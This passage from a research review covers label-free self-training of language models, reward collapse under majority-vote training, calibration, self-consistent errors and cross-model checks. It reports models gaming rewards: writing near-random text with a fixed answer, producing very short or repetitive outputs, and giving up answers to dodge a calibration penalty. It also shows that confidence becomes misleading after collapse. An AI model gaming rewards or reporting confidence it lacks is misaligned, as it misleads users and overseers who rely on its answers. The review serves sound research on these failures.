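Huang and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models before the revisions, after them, or at every round. They recommend calibrating at every round in their abstract, but a single calibration at the end gave the lowest ECE. Calibrating first or at every round left Llama with a higher ECE than revision alone. Sumit and colleagues' loop suggests that calibrating first probably failed because a correction fitted to an earlier state becomes outdated as confidence changes.

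Training that selects good answers can also make a model overconfident. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, report that repeated training on successful reasoning raises accuracy but considerably worsens calibration. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels also damages calibration, so the harm does not depend on the model rewarding itself. In tests on Qwen3-4B, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and training on preferred replies made confidence less reliable.

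### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In the rodeo example, the pushes from Idaho and Texas samples cancelled out, but they no longer do when the model is rewarded for matching the majority. If Idaho is the majority answer, each Idaho sample gets a reward of 1 and pushes z up by 0.3, while each Texas sample gets 0 and has no effect. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and training keeps pushing z up until the model always answers Idaho.

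He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to one round of rewards is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

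They checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a similar reward for high token probabilities. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start. In two cases it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one it switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

Even so, accuracy can improve at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each problem from the model and rewarded those that matched the most common one. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems kept out of training roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy was about as high as when training on the correct answers.

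On the third and hardest training set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped towards its maximum. The researchers found that the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. Answers that never vary earn the maximum reward, as they do with KnowRL's agreement reward.

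After such a collapse, agreement is a misleading measure of confidence because it is close to 1 for every problem, even though almost every answer is wrong. A person who saw only the model's own signals would conclude that it had mastered the subject.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five different label-free rewards, all on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Some rewards measured agreement between responses, and others measured the model's confidence in its own tokens. The model exploited them in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings they found for the majority-vote reward, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

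The timing of collapse also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, but a distilled 1.5B reasoning model did not collapse during the run. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that training on self-supervised rewards generalised for Qwen models in mathematics and science but not for Llama models. They attribute the difference to how much relevant text was in the models' pretraining data.

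### Certainty without collapse

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the reward eventually rose while accuracy fell.

The model's confidence rose even when its accuracy was stable. With 32 problems, agreement among the model's answers soon reached 1 while accuracy stayed high. In a harsher test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the untrained model tended to agree on a wrong answer. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and agreement was still approaching 1. Even so, accuracy on other competition problems improved.

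So a model can become better at mathematics and lose the signal that would have exposed its mistakes. Before training, 45% agreement among its answers to one of these problems would have been a reason for doubt. After training, the model would give the same wrong answer nearly every time, which makes it a self-consistent error.

### Why more problems make collapse more likely

The formula for p′ treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why a model would give one answer to all of them, or why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both to parameters that the problems share. Some parameters affect only one problem, and others, such as a general preference for a certain number, affect every answer in the same way. With 1,000 problems, a parameter specific to one problem receives a thousandth of the training signal, while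 a shared parameter receives a contribution from every problem.

In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. Let zᵢ be the log-odds of + on problem i. It changes at the rate

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. F is the average push from the majority reward. With three samples per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. It is positive if the model leans towards + and negative if it leans towards −.

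If half of the problems lean each way, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel, and the model settles on the answer it already favours for each problem. But chance will tilt the balance slightly, say towards +. On a problem where p is still between 0.21 and 0.79, a small tilt strengthens the push towards + or weakens the push towards −, so the tilt grows. On problems that the model has already settled, the tilt shrinks. The outcome depends on which of the two terms acts faster. Because of the factor 1/N, having more problems slows the first term and gives the tilt more time to take over.

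In simulations where λ was 0.1 and the model initially gave its most likely answer to each problem a probability of 62%, the outcome changed at about 536 problems. With fewer, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near its starting level. With more, the model ended up giving every problem the same answer, so the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance.

Ding then trained a small network to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built without any shared direction never collapsed, and adding a strong one back made nearly every run collapse. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes collapse, but the theory was worse at predicting individual runs. The best predictor, which used measurements from the untrained network, was right in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. In one setting where the theory predicted no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.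 Ding did not test language models.

A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network became confident in a different pattern, unrelated to the sums. Checking whether a model's answers vary across problems would therefore miss some collapses.

### How wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters also explain the early gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each, and compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers. In batches of 64 or more, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own reward, and the rest came from the other problems.

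A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems that had both right and wrong answers, yet the combined update still made a right answer more likely on 82% of them. Updates from correct votes tend to change the model in similar ways that improve its mathematics, while updates from wrong votes are unrelated to each other and mostly cancel out.

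The researchers tested this explanation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates, which is 1 if the two point the same way. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they flipped 20% of the labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length. The harm depends on whether the errors have something in common, which fits Ding's account of collapse. The results also suggest that misconceptions shared across many questions would do more damage than unrelated mistakes, though these experiments covered only mathematics.

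Training on majority votes improved the model's accuracy but made its confidence less well calibrated. The gap between the average majority reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during training, while in a parallel run with true labels it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. On the test set MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers by less than 3. Training on true labels raised majority accuracy by 10 points. Most of the improvement from training on votes came from the model giving its existing majority answer more often.

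These runs were short. Twenty steps of 256 problems make about 5,000 attempts, whereas accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' run began to fall after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps had begun to add up slightly faster than chance would explain.

Methods that use agreement to decide which votes to trust have to allow for this inflation. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *RESTRAIN* that small majorities in Qwen3-4B-Base were often wrong, so they gave less weight to problems with low agreement. They calculated these weights once, from agreement in a frozen copy of the untrained model, which worked better than updating them during training.

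## Where do label-free gains stop, and what outside information helps?

Models repeat some wrong answers in every sample even before any self-training, and training on agreement cannot teach them to doubt these answers.

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For each wrong answer at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

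The low sampling temperature makes answers more alike than they would be at temperature 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability rises to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.988, so all 15 samples repeat the error 83% of the time. At temperature 1, even ten samples would all repeat it only 35% of the time. Some of the errors in the count would therefore produce disagreement in methods that sample at temperature 1.

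Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on two sets of answers for each model. The first set's errors were all self-consistent, and the second set's were drawn from the rest. The two sets had equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of right answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Labels | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings (semantic entropy) | No | 0.46 | 0.88 |
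| Token probability | No | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | No | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia | Yes | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | Yes | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The score of 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. The researchers selected errors with no spread, while a few right answers do vary, so spread could not do better than guessing. The other rows are more informative because the researchers did not use those detectors to select the errors. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets, P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on these errors. A label-free signal can therefore catch some of them if it measures something other than agreement.

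### A ceiling that falls as models improve

The share of errors that a model repeats consistently limits what training on agreement can achieve. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, several times each. It gives the same right answer every time on 60 and the same wrong answer every time on 10. On the other 30, its answers vary and its final answer is wrong. If it learned to report exactly how often its answers agree, it would be certain of 70 answers, and 10 of those would be wrong.

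If a share u of the errors are self-consistent, a confidence score that perfectly tracks agreement can reach an AUROC of at most 1 − u/2, because scattered errors rank below every right answer but self-consistent errors tie with the right answers. In the example, u is 1/4, so the ceiling is 0.875. Suppose a larger model repeats 80 right answers and makes the same 10 self-consistent errors but only 10 scattered ones. Agreement now exposes only half of its errors, so its ceiling is 0.75, even though its repeated answers are slightly more reliable (89% right instead of 86%).

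This ceiling applies to a model that copies agreement exactly. A model that learns agreement imperfectly could do better if its internal states for self-consistent errors resembled those for questions on which its answers usually vary. However, the internal states for the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied mostly resembled those for right answers. Among other label-free methods, SECL's trained confidence never separated right answers from wrong ones as well as its P(True) signal did. KnowRL's gains also plateaued, though this may only mean that its reward had reached its maximum.

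### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Tan and colleagues leave open what causes self-consistent errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether reasoning before the answer contributes to them. It runs Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, so each model's parameters stay the same across the comparison. The models answered every problem eight times at temperature 0.6.

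The main measure is the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and those five are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Then C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five were 12, C would be 1.

On MATH-500, switching reasoning on raised the average of C from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32B model. C rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the 8B model's average rose from 0.650 to 0.771.

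These averages cover different problems, because C can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong answers. The 8B model had 117 such problems in MATH-500 without reasoning but only 25, presumably harder ones, with reasoning. On the 21 problems common to both sets, C rose by less, from 0.374 to 0.457, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.08 to 0.24. The main evidence that reasoning raises C is that C rose in all nine matched comparisons that had enough problems.

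Reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the model is mostly wrong. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the share of problems on which it got fewer than half of its answers right fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. Across all ten combinations, the average share fell from 37% to 14%.

The number of problems with at least two errors, multiplied by the average of C, combines these two effects. This product falls from about 44 to 13 on MATH-500, but only from about 88 to 77 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning therefore removed most of the 8B model's repeated errors in mathematics but few in science, although the remaining errors in both were more alike.

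Agreement also became a slightly worse signal of correctness. For the 8B model, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together, though it did not fall on every individual benchmark. In a rule that Althoubi fitted to combine six signals, a high token probability for the final answer counted towards the answer being correct when the 8B model did not use reasoning, but against it when the model did. Because the rule also accounted for the other five signals, token probability alone might still have been higher for correct answers. Even so, a method like CoKE, which sorts questions by token probability, would need fresh testing before use on a reasoning model.

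Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and even training with labels cannot raise this limit. If a model either knows the answer to a multiple-choice question or picks at random, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, where a is its accuracy and c is the chance rate. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond right, which gives K = 0.18, so more than half of its right answers were guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that no signal could exceed an AUROC of 0.735 for this model, and agreement reached 0.605.

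### A second model as a reader

A different model may not share the first one's misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama is five times as large, so its greater knowledge probably explains part of the difference.

Tan and colleagues use this in a *cross-model probe*. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

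Most of the benefit came from the reader model. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations detected that model's self-consistent errors on SciQ with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best combination gave Qwen2.5-7B's probe zero weight. Even readers with 3 billion parameters scored 0.81 alone. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a model has little private information about its own errors.

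Both probes need labelled answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) avoids labels by computing a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the error. The method needs one pass through the second model, which generates no text.

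On MMLU, a second model's perplexity on the first model's answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the spread of the first model's own token probabilities. The experiments used models of 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. Results on trivia were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions with supporting passages, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's perplexity on its own answers, possibly because a right answer with an unusual name also has high perplexity.

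*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) draws two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instead of the usual ten from one model. Its extra signal is the similarity among one model's answers minus their similarity to the other models' answers. If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the signal is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, wrong answers had significantly higher values than right ones. Disagreement between models therefore revealed errors that a single model's samples did not.

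### Mistakes that models share

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

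This is consistent with the 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is also wrong on 30% of the questions where the first model makes self-consistent errors, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the overlap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. The overlap is even smaller if the second model must repeat its answer in every sample. A more capable second model gets fewer of the questions wrong, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to match the first model's answer.

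The same pattern appears among recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the evidence is worth roughly that of

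n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this correlation, since a wrong key counts against all three strong judges at once. Frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three, because the added judges were much less accurate.

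The correlation can be even stronger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

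*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measures how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer, an error that no agreement-based method can detect. The panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families, so using different models reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent.

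| Benchmark | All four models wrong in the same way | Accuracy of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The panel was unanimous and wrong on only 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions because its four models seldom agreed. When they did agree, they were wrong 23.1% of the time, so they must have been unanimous on about 13% of questions. Some of the unanimous errors came from a shared habit, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. However, the panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA Diamond, so these rates may not hold where the models do better.

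### Choosing which answers to label

Labels can reveal an error that every model makes, but they cost more than another model's opinion. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, try to make a few labels go further. They train Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and obtain the true answer for 20% of each batch:

1. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
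2. One small classifier estimates from the model's activations, the lengths of the responses and the spread of answers whether this label is right. Training keeps the labels that look most reliable.
3. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how far a wrong label would distort training. The researchers obtain true answers where the estimated distortion is largest.
4. Training discards the rest.

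The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Majority votes only | 20% labelled at random | 20% labelled by this method | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% barely helped, because wrong votes on the other problems still led to collapse. The selective method closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority votes and full labels. Choosing the right problems to label explains only part of this gain, because dropping all the unlabelled problems also improved random labelling.

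Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and their selection rule would work poorly for calibration. The training algorithm pushes each response up or down by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose three of four responses say A, one says B, and B is right. Rewarding the majority answer pushes each A response up by 0.58 and the B response down by 1.73. Rewarding the true answer reverses every push, and the distance between the two sets of pushes is 4. Now suppose all four say A and A is wrong. The four responses earn equal rewards whether they are scored by the vote or by the true answer, so there is no push in either case and the distance is 0.

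The rule therefore ranks self-consistent errors last. That makes sense for teaching mathematics, since the model gave no correct response to these problems that training could reinforce. But checking whether answers agree cannot reveal these errors, so someone who wanted better confidence estimates would label unanimous answers first. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Programs and documents as checkers

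Programs and retrieved documents can provide outside information without anyone marking each answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that these two kinds of tool affect confidence in opposite ways. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a tool, with a prompt that let it use one, and after reinforcement learning to use one. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings. AIME is a mathematics competition for US high-school students.

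| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Document search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Document search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it contains the answer.

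Better documents can still reduce calibration error. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the model trained to search answered 35% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.61. With live web search, it answered 76% correctly, with an ECE of 0.21. If all of this error was overconfidence, the ECE fell because the model was right more often, while its average confidence rose only from about 0.96 to 0.97. However, its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.66.

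To improve the confidence itself, Xuan and colleagues needed an answer key. They first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the mark for correctness. ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. Under that reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a right answer with zero confidence, so the model can avoid the penalty by giving up. Their replacement gives

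1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one,

where q is the stated confidence and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. Every right answer now earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. If the two constants are equal, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. ECE fell to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, with no loss of accuracy.

Running code was not enough for good calibration either. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. On AIME 2024, the model trained to use Python had an ECE of 0.69, and training with the new reward lowered it only to 0.57.

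### Cost and reach

These sources of outside information differ in whether the cost recurs with every question and in which errors they can reveal.

| Source | Main cost | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model that reads the answer | One pass per answer | Errors specific to the first model | Misconceptions the models share |
| Several models that answer separately | A full answer from each model | Errors specific to one model | Misconceptions the models share |
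| A program | Writing and running code for each problem | Slips in calculation, invalid steps | Misread problems, wrong facts |
| Retrieved documents | A search for each question | Missing or outdated facts | Facts that the documents omit or get wrong |
| Labels | A person's work or an existing answer key | Any error among the labelled answers | Unlabelled errors that look like right answers |

Querying fewer models can reduce some of the recurring computation. Liu first asks two models and brings in two more only when the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. But the procedure stops when the first two models agree, so it accepts any error they share.

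Another option is to use other models only during training, so that the trained model can answer alone. Liu fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions that matched the consensus of a panel of models, and obtained most of the accuracy gain that correct labels gave. Liu did not measure confidence, but the panel could also supply confidence targets, set lower when other models disagree with an answer that the model being trained always repeats.
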